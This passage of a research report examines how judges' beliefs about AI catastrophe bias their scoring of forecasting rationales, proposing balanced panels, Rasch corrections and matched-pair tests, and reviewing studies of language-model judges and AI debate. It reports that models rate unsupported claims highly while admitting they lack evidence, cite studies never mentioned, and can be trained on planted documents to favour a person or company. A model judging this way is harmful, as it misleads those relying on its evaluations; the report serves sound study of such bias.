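Bias could also affect which sceptics win. Bates built his calculation on a model by Joe Carlsmith, and Chow and colleagues used AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra. Open Philanthropy had listed Carlsmith's and Cotra's work as broadly representing its judges' views. These may just have been the most detailed models available, but the judges would still have found sceptics who argued within their framework easier to follow than those who thought it was misguided, as Schukraft had feared.

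Nobody can tell from the published contest results whether the panel scored the entries fairly. A reader of the forum version of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* complained that the judges had not explained which points they found useful and which they rejected. Schukraft himself wrote that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners.

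### How the mix of judges changes the result

The invented scores at the start of this report show how much the choice of panel can matter. Concerned judges gave the high-risk rationale 8 and the low-risk one 4, while sceptics gave them 5 and 7. Suppose an organiser hires four judges and averages their scores.

| Panel | High-risk rationale | Low-risk rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three concerned, one sceptic | 7.25 | 4.75 | +2.5 |
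| Two concerned, two sceptics | 6.5 | 5.5 | +1 |
| One concerned, three sceptics | 5.75 | 6.25 | −0.5 |

The high-risk rationale wins easily on the first panel and loses on the last, although no judge has changed a score. More generally, if c is the share of concerned judges, Q the true difference in quality and A the effect of agreement, the difference between the averages is

Q + (2c − 1)A

The whole case for balance is that c is 1/2 on an even panel, so the second term disappears and only Q remains. With Q at 1 and A at 3, as in the invented scores, the two rationales tie when a third of the judges are concerned, and the worse one wins if fewer are.

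Choosing judges at random from a balanced pool does not guarantee a balanced panel. If half of a large pool belongs to each camp, a random panel of four will include at least three sceptics 31% of the time, and the worse rationale will then win. With twelve judges, the worse rationale wins only about 7% of the time, though another 12% of panels produce a tie. Fixing the number of judges from each camp in advance is safer.

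An organiser who can't find equal numbers of judges from each camp can average the scores within each camp, then average the two results. Three concerned judges and one sceptic would then produce a difference of 1 point, as an even panel would. But the lone sceptic's personal tastes would count as much as those of the other three judges combined. Every judge should also score both rationales, so that a severe judge doesn't lower the score of only one.

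### When one camp is more biased than the other

An evenly split panel cancels the agreement effect only if the effect is equally large in both camps. Otherwise, the panel's result is off by half the difference between the two camps' effects. The invented panel's 1-point advantage for the high-risk rationale is correct if agreement adds 3 points in both camps. But if agreement adds twice as much for concerned judges as for sceptics, 4 points compared with 2, the same scores mean that the rationales are equally good.

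Nobody has measured this bias in the two AI camps, so the nearest evidence comes from American politics. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments on whether people judge information more favourably when it suits their politics. Liberals and conservatives showed about the same amount of bias. Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this conclusion did not follow, objecting to how the meta-analysis selected experiments and how it defined bias. The second objection resembles the Bayesian defence.

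Opponents in this dispute later tried to get past it by designing a study together. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published evidence that conservatives are more rigid, that both sides are alike, or that people at both extremes are more rigid. They listed 44 ways others had measured rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change their beliefs in response to evidence.

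Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting each statement, and rated it again. The statements came in pairs, with one favorable to each side. For example, some people read that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents, and others that state economies do better under Republican governors. The researchers had first tested the statements and sources on about 2,000 people and dropped sources that one side trusted much more than the other did.

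| | Participants | Average move by liberals | Average move by conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 2,455 | 20.4 points | 17.7 points |
| Second study | 3,726 | 14.7 points | 12.8 points |

Conservatives changed their beliefs slightly less in both studies. People with more extreme views also tended to change their beliefs less, but a typical difference in extremity (one standard deviation) corresponded to no more than 1.5 points of change. Bowes and colleagues concluded that broad claims about a strong link between ideology and belief updating are probably unwarranted.

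Liberals moved about 15% further than conservatives. If the agreement effect were likewise 15% larger among concerned judges than among sceptics, balance would work well, because the difference would distort the result of the hypothetical, evenly split panel by only about 0.2 points.

However, belief updating differs from the agreement effect. The averages combine welcome and unwelcome statements, so two groups could move equally far overall while one of them favoured its own side much more. No one rated the quality of an argument, either. The AI camps are also much smaller than American political parties and recruit their members differently. A dispute between specialists may be less symmetrical than one between voters. In Koehler's study of telepathy research, for example, sceptics seemed more biased than believers.

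### Errors that both camps share

An even panel can't remove a bias that pushes all the judges the same way. Raters of geopolitical forecasts tended to reward length. If the high-risk rationale were longer and every judge gave it an extra point for its length, that would account for all of the even panel's 1-point difference. Hiring more judges from each camp would make the average steadier but wouldn't remove this bias.

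A panel drawn from both camps can also miss mistakes that the camps share. Both camps in the 2023 collaboration expected AI to outperform people at nearly all cognitive work by 2100. If they are wrong, a rationale could rest on that expectation without concerned or sceptical judges objecting, and probably only someone outside both camps would notice the mistake.

The camps may also disagree about what good reasoning is, as they did in that project over long theoretical arguments. An average of their scores would then be a compromise between two standards, and it would shift if one camp changed its mind about such arguments, even if its views on AI stayed the same.

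### Who counts as a sceptic

To balance a panel, the organiser has to decide who belongs to which camp. If four judges put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, 3%, 3% and 30%, a dividing line at 1% gives one sceptic and three concerned judges, while a line at 10% gives three sceptics and one concerned judge. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem in its collaboration by recruiting from the two ends of the range, but that method leaves out everybody in between, who might make good judges because weaker beliefs usually mean less bias.

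Some views don't fit on the scale. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does might put the risk at 1% and mark down both rationales for discussing the wrong problem. If she sat on the panel as a sceptic, her scores would not offset the other camp's bias in the average.

The person who chooses the judges can also bias the panel unintentionally. A concerned organiser looking for sceptics will tend to think of those she finds reasonable, who probably share many of her assumptions. Letting each camp nominate its own judges would solve this, but the camps might send their best advocates. Little and Nunnari's second study suggests that people with a case to make take in information less even-handedly, so these nominees could have larger biases that would need to cancel out.

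### Whether an even split takes a side

Choosing an equal number of judges from each camp can suggest that the two camps are equally likely to be right. Someone who thinks one of the AI camps is plainly mistaken may object to an even split, just as they would object to giving astrologers half the seats on an astronomy panel.

An evenly split panel removes the agreement effect whichever camp is right about AI, whether the true risk is 0.1% or 50%. But this assumes that judges in both camps are equally good at recognising quality. Astrologers would be a poor choice for half of a panel judging astronomy, because they presumably can't tell good astronomy from bad, so their scores would mean very little.

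To justify an uneven split, an organiser would need evidence of judging skill that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI catastrophe. For example, the organiser could first have judges rate arguments about puzzles with known answers, then drop those who did badly, whatever their camp. Accuracy in the 2022 tournament gives little reason to favour either side.

A panel that matched the proportions of some wider population would be no more neutral than an even split. AI researchers, professional forecasters and the American public would each give a different ratio, and choosing among them means deciding whose opinion should count. An even split at least has the clear purpose of stopping opinions about AI from deciding the score. But it also discards whatever the judges know about AI that would justify favouring one conclusion.

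### Requiring approval from both camps

Averaging lets a rationale's high scores from one camp offset its low scores from the other. An organiser could instead require both camps to approve. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, works this way. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. The system infers these divisions from the ratings rather than asking people which side they are on.

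A simple version for rationales would use the lower of the two camps' average scores. The Future Fund had planned a rule roughly equivalent to using the higher average, since an entrant could win by persuading either the fund or the superforecasters. The table compares the three rules and adds an invented cautious rationale that both camps score 6.

| | Concerned judges | Sceptical judges | Average | Lower score | Higher score |
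|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rationale | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Low-risk rationale | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Cautious rationale | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Taking the lower score means using the score from the camp that disagrees with a rationale. In this example, that removes the agreement effect, because the opposing camp's scores never included the 3-point bonus. The rule also removes the reward for inflating the score of a rationale the judge agrees with. If the sceptics gave the low-risk rationale 10 instead of 7, its average would rise to 7 and it would win under averaging, but its lower score would stay at 4.

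But using the lower score, unlike averaging, can change which rationale ranks higher when one camp marks more severely. If the sceptics marked everything 2 points lower, they would give the high-risk rationale 3 and the low-risk one 5. The high-risk rationale would still lead by a point on average, but its lower score would be 3, against 4 for the low-risk rationale. An organiser would therefore have to adjust for severity before using the lower score.

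The cautious rationale wins under the approval rule although neither camp thinks it is the best. It might deserve to win if both camps approve because it uses evidence they both accept and answers each side's strongest objections. Rubrics for forecasting rationales use similar criteria. But a writer could also get 6 from everyone by saying that experts disagree, avoiding every disputed step and choosing a number in the middle, so approval from both camps doesn't show whether the writer answered the objections or just avoided saying anything people would object to.

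It also gives each camp a veto. If the risk really is high and sceptics can't see it, the best rationale will fail because of their mistake. Likewise, a sound low-risk rationale will fail if concerned judges can't accept it. Community Notes can tolerate this because people can usually check a note's claim, and leaving a post without a note is often better than adding a bad one. In a contest about AI catastrophe, judges have to assess exactly the point that divides the camps. If the organiser set the pass mark at 6, only the cautious rationale would pass, and the contest would never reward a strong argument that one side was wrong.

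## Whether judges' priors can be measured and subtracted

An evenly split panel cancels the agreement effect only if the effect is equally large in both camps. An organiser could instead ask judges what they believe about AI, estimate how many points those beliefs added to their scores, and subtract those points. Some language examinations correct candidates' marks for strict and lenient examiners in a similar way. Correcting for belief is harder, because the organiser must know how good the rationales were to work out how far belief distorted the scores.

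### What to ask the judges

| What each judge reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Probability of AI catastrophe by 2100, with "catastrophe" defined | Shows how far the judge is from a rationale's conclusion |
| Year when AI will probably outperform people at most cognitive work | Distinguishes judges who think AI is safe from those who think it is far off |
| Range within which the estimate could move after a month of study | Distinguishes firm beliefs from tentative ones |
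| Groups, forums and events the judge regularly takes part in | Shows which community may have supplied the prior |
| Employer and main funders | Shows whether the judge has a stake in the answer |
| Politics, including views on regulating AI | Shows whether the estimate comes with a wider set of opinions |

Two judges who state the same prior can score arguments very differently. Suppose both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%, but one worked this out alone from a few papers, while the other belongs to a group whose members all say about 10%, trust the same five researchers and want the same laws. The second judge may favour any rationale that cites those researchers or uses the group's vocabulary, whatever probability it reaches. An ideological prior like this can therefore affect scores in ways that the stated probability does not predict.

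The organiser can check for this by comparing judges who gave the same probability but have different ties, though that takes a lot of judges. On a panel of twelve, the most worried judges may be the same people who attend the meetups and work for the same funder, and no calculation can then separate the three influences.

Before seeing any scores, the organiser should also decide whether to measure agreement by distance in percentage points or in odds. Someone who tried both and reported whichever produced the larger effect would exaggerate the bias.

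Judges should answer these questions several weeks before rating, as Edwards and Smith's students did. Asking just before rating could influence the scores, and asking only afterwards would pick up any change of mind caused by the rationales. The order of questions and ratings made no difference in Deans-Browne and Singmann's experiment, but their arguments were short, and reading many long rationales could change more minds. Asking for the probability again at the end would show whether it did.

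All judges should answer in the same format, because the format changed people's answers in the AI Impacts poll. A blank reading "1 in ___" would suit very low estimates, whereas a button marked "less than 1%" would hide most of the differences between sceptics.

### The score as a sum of four parts

In words, the model is:

score = quality of the rationale + severity of the judge + agreement effect × agreement + error

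In symbols, for rationale i and judge j:

S_ij = Q_i + s_j + A × g_ij + e_ij

Q is the score the rationale would get from a judge of average severity who did not accept its conclusion. The severity term, s, is negative for a harsh judge and positive for a lenient one. Agreement, g, is 1 if the judge accepts the conclusion and 0 if not, but it could fall in between if the judge partly accepts it. A is the number of points that full agreement adds. The error, e, covers everything else, such as tiredness, a misread sentence or a dislike of the writer's style.

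In the invented scores, a concerned judge gave the high-risk rationale 8. If the rationale's quality is worth 5, the judge is neither harsh nor lenient, and agreement adds 3, then 8 = 5 + 0 + 3 × 1 + 0. A harsher judge with the same beliefs but a severity of −2 would give it 6. After the organiser subtracts severity and agreement, both scores are 5.

### How Rasch models estimate severity and bias

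Simple addition treats every point on the scale as equal, but a judge may hand out 7s freely and almost never give a 10. Many-facet Rasch models, which are common in language testing, allow for this. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide written by Thomas Eckes, gives the basic equation:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a judge gives a score of k rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the text, and β is the difficulty of the criterion, which is included because judges may award marks for clarity more readily than for base rates. α is the judge's severity, which is now higher for a stricter judge, and τ_k is the difficulty of reaching score k from the score below.

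Suppose θ is 2, β is 0.5, and τ for the step from 6 to 7 is 0. A judge with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 1, so she is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 7 as a 6. A judge with a severity of 1.5 has log-odds of 0, so she is equally likely to give either score. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same equation for the quality of written summaries, a task fairly close to grading rationales.

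A computer program looks for the values that best explain all the scores together. If one judge gives lower marks than her colleagues to nearly everything they have all read, the best explanation is that she is strict. Eckes found in *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* that even professional examiners for a test of German differed greatly in how strict they were, although their overall ratings were fairly consistent. According to the Council of Europe guide, even rigorous training is unlikely to reduce these differences to an acceptable level, which is a good reason to correct for them afterwards.

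The model can also include a bias term for each pair of judge and text. The program predicts a score from the text's quality and the judge's severity, then compares this with the actual score. In one of the guide's examples, an examiner gave a candidate a total of 12 points on three criteria, while the model predicted 9.1. The gap was not statistically significant at the usual level because it came from only three scores. An organiser will rarely be able to show that one judge was unfair to one rationale.

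Combining scores from many judges makes a pattern easier to find. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) did this with ratings of hate speech in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, and found that people were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group. An equivalent model for arguments about AI catastrophe would include a term for each combination of a judge's camp and a rationale's conclusion.

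The rating model needs a term for judges' priors from the start. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) gives every judge a separate bias towards every subject, but treats these biases as independent and averaging zero. This is reasonable for personal quirks, but if a sceptic marks down ten high-risk rationales, the model would treat the ten biases as unrelated.

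Mignemi and colleagues also criticise common models for assuming that a judge behaves the same way throughout a session and that one text doesn't affect the score of the next. A decent rationale could lose marks because it comes after a brilliant one, so each judge should read the rationales in a different random order.

### Why both camps must score the same rationales

Suppose concerned judges had scored only the high-risk rationale and sceptics only the low-risk one. The organiser would have an 8 and a 7, and could not tell whether the 8 came from a better rationale, more lenient judges or a larger agreement effect. The Council of Europe guide describes the same problem when groups of examiners have no candidates in common. If one group gives lower marks, nobody can tell whether it is stricter or had weaker candidates.

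The judges don't all have to read everything, as long as there is enough overlap in what they read. In the guide's main example, one of 18 examiners re-marked two essays from each of the other 17. Without him, the panel would have split into three groups that couldn't be compared. *The Analysis of Rater Effects* describes an easier solution for 8,296 school scripts. Two of 16 raters, chosen at random, marked each script, and there were so many scripts that this linked all the raters.

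V-Dem (2018), a project in which experts rate countries' political systems, encourages some experts to rate a second country so that it can compare how different experts use the scale. It also has experts rate the same hypothetical cases. Judges of AI rationales could likewise all score a few rationales on an unrelated subject, such as volcanic eruptions, which would measure how harshly each judge scores without involving their views on AI.

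These links are enough to compare severity, but estimating the agreement effect requires judges from both camps to score both high-risk and low-risk rationales. If a single judge linked the two camps, her views about AI would affect every comparison.

### Three explanations for the same four scores

Even when both camps have read everything, the organiser can't tell how biased each camp is. In the invented scores, concerned judges gave the high-risk rationale 8 and the low-risk one 4, while sceptics gave them 5 and 7. Each row below fits all four scores exactly.

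| | Quality of high-risk rationale | Quality of low-risk rationale | Agreement adds, for concerned judges | Agreement adds, for sceptics | Sceptics' leniency compared with concerned judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal bias | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Concerned judges more biased | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | +1 |
| Sceptics more biased | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

In the second row, for example, the sceptics' score of 7 for the low-risk rationale is the sum of 4 for quality, 2 for agreement and 1 for leniency. The high-risk rationale is better by 1 point in the first row, equal in the second and better by 2 points in the third. A thousand more judges would make the four averages more precise but would not show which row is right.

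The organiser can calculate the two camps' combined bias from the scores, and it is 6 points in every row. But the organiser can't tell from the scores how much of that bias comes from each camp, and needs to know that before saying which side's rationale is better.

Test designers have the same problem when a question seems to favour one group of candidates. Wallin and Huang (2026) give an example with five questions in *Differential Item Functioning*. The first three are fair, and the last two are easier for one group, by 0.6 and 0.8 on the model's scale. A researcher who wrongly assumes the fifth question is fair will conclude that the group is more able by 0.8 and that the first three questions are biased against it. This conclusion fits the answers as well as the correct one does.

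One way to recover the correct account in their example is to assume that most of the questions are fair. That assumption makes little sense for AI rationales, because each has a conclusion that one camp dislikes.

Another way is to use outside knowledge. In the Council of Europe guide, women's essays received higher marks than men's. Eckes saw no bias in this, because earlier research had led him to expect women to write slightly better. No such research exists on whether high-risk or low-risk rationales are better, and people often collect ratings to find that out.

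Each of the three rows requires a different leniency, so measuring judges' severity on rationales about volcanoes would decide between them if bias only ever added points for agreement. But judges may also take points off for disagreement, as Edwards and Smith's theory implies. Suppose both rationales are worth 5 and both camps are equally severe. If concerned judges add 3 points for agreement and take off 1 for disagreement, while sceptics add 2 and take off nothing, the scores are again 8, 4, 5 and 7.

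### How to choose between the explanations

The organiser could include matched pairs of rationales, each with a high-risk and a low-risk version. Suppose concerned judges score the high-risk version of a pair 4 points above the low-risk one, while sceptics score the low-risk version 2 points higher. If the two versions are equally good, concerned judges have a 4-point bias towards the high-risk version and sceptics have a 2-point bias towards the low-risk one. Subtracting these biases from the scores in the table implies that the two real rationales are equally good.

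This works only if the versions are exactly equal in quality. If the high-risk version is 1 point better and both camps have a bias of 3, concerned judges will rate it 4 points above the other version and unconcerned judges will rate it 2 points below. The organiser will then wrongly conclude that concerned judges are twice as biased. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* gives the same warning about tests, where results can mislead if even one question that researchers rely on as fair is biased. A short invented text may also provoke less bias than a full rationale by a recognisable kind of writer.

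An editor can also plant the same error in a high-risk and a low-risk rationale, such as a percentage that contradicts the figures beside it. If concerned judges notice it in 30% of high-risk rationales and 70% of low-risk ones, while sceptics notice it about equally often in both, the concerned judges are probably the more biased group. The penalty for the error also gives a scale for the size of the bias. If judges who notice the error deduct 1.5 points, an agreement effect of 3 points equals the penalty for two such errors.

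But the detection rates can't be converted into points of bias, because a judge who checks both sides equally carefully can still score her own more generously. The error may also matter more to one argument than to the other, even if it is worded identically in both.

The third option is to hire judges with no firm view. If they prefer the high-risk rationale by 1 point, the first row of the table is probably right, since neutral readers tend not to show myside bias.

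The difficulty is that people without a view on AI catastrophe often know little about it and may judge arguments by different standards. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, compared ratings of the same 304 online debate arguments by experts and by students new to the task. Agreement on overall quality was .44 among the experts and .13 among experts and students together, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even a model that perfectly predicted the students' average ratings would miss the experts' by about 0.7 points on a three-point scale. There were only three experts, and they had devised the rating scheme themselves, which gave them an unusual advantage in agreeing with one another.

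*Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (Ng, Lauscher and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap between linguists and crowd workers. Agreement between the two groups' average ratings was .53 for answers on a question-and-answer site but only .19 for debate posts. Judges without a view may therefore differ most from experts on debate posts, the kind of text most like an AI rationale.

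### When the correction removes insight

A judge may score high-risk rationales higher because she understands them better. Suppose she has studied AI systems for ten years and now puts the risk at 30%. She gives a high-risk rationale an 8 because it answers a technical objection that the sceptics on the panel have never come across. The model includes only her agreement with the conclusion and her high score, so it treats her extra points as an agreement effect and subtracts them. If a sceptic scores such rationales lower because he has found a real weakness in the standard argument for AI risk, the model removes that difference too.

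The hate-speech ratings are open to the same doubt. People who saw more hate in comments about their own group may have been oversensitive, or may have recognised insults that outsiders missed, and the statistics would be identical in either case.

It can help to have judges give written reasons. If a judge says that the rationale answers an objection, someone from the other camp can check whether it does, and the organiser can keep the points that pass. The organiser could also test how well judges understand each side by asking them to state its case in terms its supporters would accept. If the best-informed judges in both camps had smaller biases than their colleagues, the agreement effect would be harder to defend as insight. Larger biases would be ambiguous, since people who know more can also find more objections to conclusions they dislike.

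A more cautious correction subtracts only the bias found in matched pairs, where knowledge of AI gives judges little reason to prefer either version. If agreement raises scores by 1 point on matched pairs and 3 points on real rationales, the organiser would subtract only 1 point. The other 2 could reflect insight, or bias that appears only when judges read a full rationale. Also publishing the original scores would let readers who trust the judges' knowledge ignore the correction.

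### What existing datasets record

Computing researchers have collected many ratings of arguments, mostly to train software, but few can be used to study whether raters agree. Of the 103 datasets Romberg and colleagues reviewed, only 24 kept each rater's scores rather than just an average or majority verdict. Five recorded where raters stood on the topic, and three recorded their political views.

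Gretz and colleagues told their raters to judge arguments "regardless of personal opinion". Their dataset of 30,497 arguments is not among the 24, so outsiders can't check whether the raters succeeded.

Some of the exceptions come close to what an AI study would need. One dataset has 1,000 rating tasks based on American newspaper editorials, each completed by six raters from a balanced group of 24 liberals and conservatives. Another records the age, gender and stance of everyone who rated its 494 items. But each item had only one rater, so a low score could mean that the argument was bad, that the rater was harsh, or that the rater was hostile to the argument's position.

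Common methods of cleaning up ratings can also hide a minority's views. In three of the datasets, researchers removed raters who disagreed too much with the others. Gretz and colleagues kept such raters but gave their ratings less weight. On a panel of nine concerned judges and three sceptics, either method could reduce the sceptics' influence because there are fewer of them.

Raters' backgrounds seem to matter for some questions and not others. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines. Party affiliation was significantly related to how they classified a comment's subject, but not to whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated or regretted it. They weren't rating quality, but the result is another reason to record scores for each criterion separately.

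The wording of a criterion can also encourage raters to use their beliefs. In their guidance for debate posts, Ng and colleagues asked whether an argument's justifications were "acceptable/believable". A sceptic who marked down a high-risk rationale because its premises seemed unbelievable would be following that instruction. A study of bias needs a separate question about how well the premises, if true, would support the conclusion.

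### A minimal study of AI-risk rationales

A small study could use 90 judges, with 30 from the concerned camp, 30 sceptics and 30 people with no firm view. Each judge would read twelve texts of similar length in random order, without authors' names:

- Four real high-risk rationales and four real low-risk ones. Two on each side contain a planted error, and different judges get the error in different rationales.
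- Four invented texts, one from each of four matched pairs. Each judge gets two high-risk versions and two low-risk ones, and half the judges in each group get the opposite versions.

The scores for the real rationales fall into twelve cells, one for each combination of judge group (three), conclusion (two), and whether the text contains an error. Each cell contains 60 scores, two from each of 30 judges. The matched pairs add six more cells of the same size.

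For every text, the judge rates how well the reasons would support the conclusion if the stated facts were true, and gives a separate overall score. The organiser also records any errors the judge mentions, the reading time and the text's place in the order. Judges answer the background questions several weeks before they rate the texts, and state their probability of catastrophe again at the end.

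The organiser should publish the test for bias before collecting any scores. A simple test uses only the matched pairs and the question about support. For each judge, the organiser subtracts the average score for low-risk versions from the average for high-risk versions. If the result is higher among concerned judges than among sceptics by more than chance would explain, that counts as bias. This test works even if the two versions differ slightly in quality, because a real difference should move both camps' results in the same direction. The versions need to be equal in quality only if the organiser wants to say which camp is more biased.

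Thirty judges in each camp would be enough to detect a fairly large bias. If judges typically differ from their camp's average by about 2 points, the study would measure the difference between the camps to within about 1 point.

| Result | How to read it |
|---|---|
| The camps differ on matched pairs and on real rationales | Bias, which probably affects the real scores too |
| They differ only on real rationales | Different knowledge or standards could explain it as well as bias |
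| They differ on neither | No sign of a bias much larger than 1 point |
| Each camp finds more planted errors in the other side's rationales | Uneven checking, even if the scores look fair |

The study would justify correcting the real scores only if its methods gave similar results. If the matched pairs and the judges with no firm view both indicated that the high-risk rationales were about 1 point better, the organiser could subtract each camp's bias with some confidence. If one method indicated no difference and the other a 2-point difference, the organiser should publish both sets of corrected scores and leave the ranking open.

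## Language models as judges, and as debaters before human judges

Recruiting ninety judges, a third of them from each AI camp, would be slow and expensive. A language model could read every rationale in a contest within hours, at little cost, and score each one several times. It also has no social ties or career in AI safety to protect. An organiser might therefore hope that it would mark consistently and favour neither camp.

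Models are less consistent judges than they seem. CIP's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes a test in which a model compared haiku in pairs, and its ranking changed considerably when the experimenters changed only the wording of the request. Keeping the wording fixed makes the scores easier to repeat, but another reasonable wording might have produced a different winner. Organisers should also hide the author's identity from a model, because the University of Zurich reports that four models gave biased judgements of texts on controversial topics when they had information about the source.

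Models are also poor judges of what persuades people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements with records of whether arguments had changed someone's mind, and finds only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and to overlap with the topic, and less to novelty. A contest for new arguments about AI risk could therefore miss some of them if models judged the entries.

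### Scoring a sentence that contains no argument

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour claims they have learned to accept. They asked models to rate the persuasiveness of single sentences from 1 to 7. A model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Its explanation for the 6 cited evidence in the sentence, although the sentence offers none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

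All 15 models in the study showed the bias. For harmful claims, the average gap between a claim and its negation ranged from 0.78 to 2.56 points across the 12 models for which the researchers list it. The largest gap in any condition was 3.4 points, over half the scale's range.

The human raters did better on these sentences, but sentences with no argument are an easy case. Deans-Browne and colleagues found that people's beliefs strongly affect how they rate arguments. The bleach test therefore doesn't show that people would grade whole rationales more fairly than models do.

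The researchers also had models grade well-written essays that had the same structure but different conclusions, a task closer to grading rationales. In another test, models judged debates in which both sides' speeches had the same structure. The table shows how many points four of the models added when an argument about a harmful claim reached the conclusion they had learned to accept.

| | Single sentences | Well-written essays | Debate speeches |
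|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 1.86 | 3.40 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.83 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

The models show similar bias on single sentences but differ greatly on essays, where Llama shows almost none, so an organiser would have to test a model on the task it will do. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Size alone doesn't seem to be enough to remove the bias, since DeepSeek v3.2, by far the largest of the 12 on the list, had a gap of 2.51 points on single sentences.

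### Asking the model to be fair

Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed with it. None removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation, and telling models to set agreement aside made the bias worse in 35–43% of conditions.

Asking models to explain their reasoning increased the bias in 40% of conditions. When OLMo-3 judged debates on harmful claims, its gap grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. The researchers also read the explanations that models gave for rating bare assertions 5 or higher. In 88% of these, the model wrote that the sentence lacked evidence but still gave it a high score, for instance because it was a "generally accepted truth". In most of the rest it referred vaguely to experts or science, and in 1% it cited particular studies or institutions that the sentence never mentioned.

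So a model can identify a flaw without adjusting its score for it. An organiser might do better to have the model list each rationale's faults and let someone else decide how much they matter. That could still be unfair if the model looked harder for faults in one side's rationales, as Mahoney's referees seem to have done when they disliked a paper's results.

Models may also struggle to accept a text's stated facts and judge only what follows from them, as human judges of matched pairs would need to do. In another of Zahraei and colleagues' tests, models received an authoritative document supporting a claim that contradicted their training. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma-2-9b went by its training instead of the document 90% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 39% and OLMo-3 19%. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that models' grading became unreliable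 when the answer key they were given conflicted with what they had learned.

### Training a model to admire someone who doesn't exist

The models' judgments about bleach could be defended as rewarding true claims, so Zahraei and colleagues invented a man, Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts to know. They trained OLMo-3 on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's persuasiveness score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect.

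These are the most striking examples, and the average changes were much smaller, between 1 and 2 points. The examples still show that the training documents changed the scores. This does not rule out truth-tracking as an explanation, although the researchers conclude that it does. Somebody who had read a thousand documents praising a man, and nothing else about him, could reasonably believe that he was smart. The scores are mistaken because the task was to rate how persuasive a sentence was, and a sentence that gives no reasons should score low even if it is true.

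The experiment also suggests that a model's prior about AI could come from its training. Developers choose much of the text a model learns from, and they train it further on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Zahraei and colleagues followed one model, Tulu-3, through its training and found that its average gap on misinformation grew from 2.44 to 3.29 points during the stage that used such pairs. A developer who consistently preferred calm answers about AI risk, or worried ones, might unintentionally give a model a prior.

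### What a model might do with AI catastrophe

Zahraei and colleagues class 442 of their study's 1,263 claims as misinformation, 348 as harmful and 473 as subjective, so most of the claims have settled answers. High confidence is justified when a model rates arguments about bleach, for example. If the model's confidence is low on AI catastrophe, its ratings may favour neither side much, just as people with mild beliefs show less bias than people with firm ones.

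None of the studies covered here reports how models grade rationales about AI catastrophe, so an organiser would have to test for bias. Asking the model for its probability of catastrophe might not be enough. GPT-4o-mini declined to answer when asked whether atheists or Jews were more moral, but it rated the bare assertion "Atheists are moral" 5 out of 7 and "Jews are moral" 2. An organiser could similarly ask the model to rate "AI will probably cause a catastrophe by 2100" and its negation.

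Matched pairs would be a better test, and they work better with models than with people because a model can score both versions, starting afresh each time. With a few hundred pairs, the organiser could estimate one model's agreement effect precisely, provided the two versions were equally good on average.

The organiser should also test whether the model favours its developer. Zahraei and colleagues warn that training a model on documents that praise a company will make it give higher ratings to arguments in the company's favour. They demonstrated this with an invented person, not a company, but the possibility matters in a dispute over whether AI companies are endangering everybody. A simple check would be to change only the company's name in a rationale that criticises its safety record and see whether the score changes.

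### Two models arguing in front of a person

People might still judge better with models' help. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

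Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested both methods in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). From 650 people, they chose 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with one or two AI advisers, whom they could question. The study included 448 sessions of each method.

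| Correct answers, before and after | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

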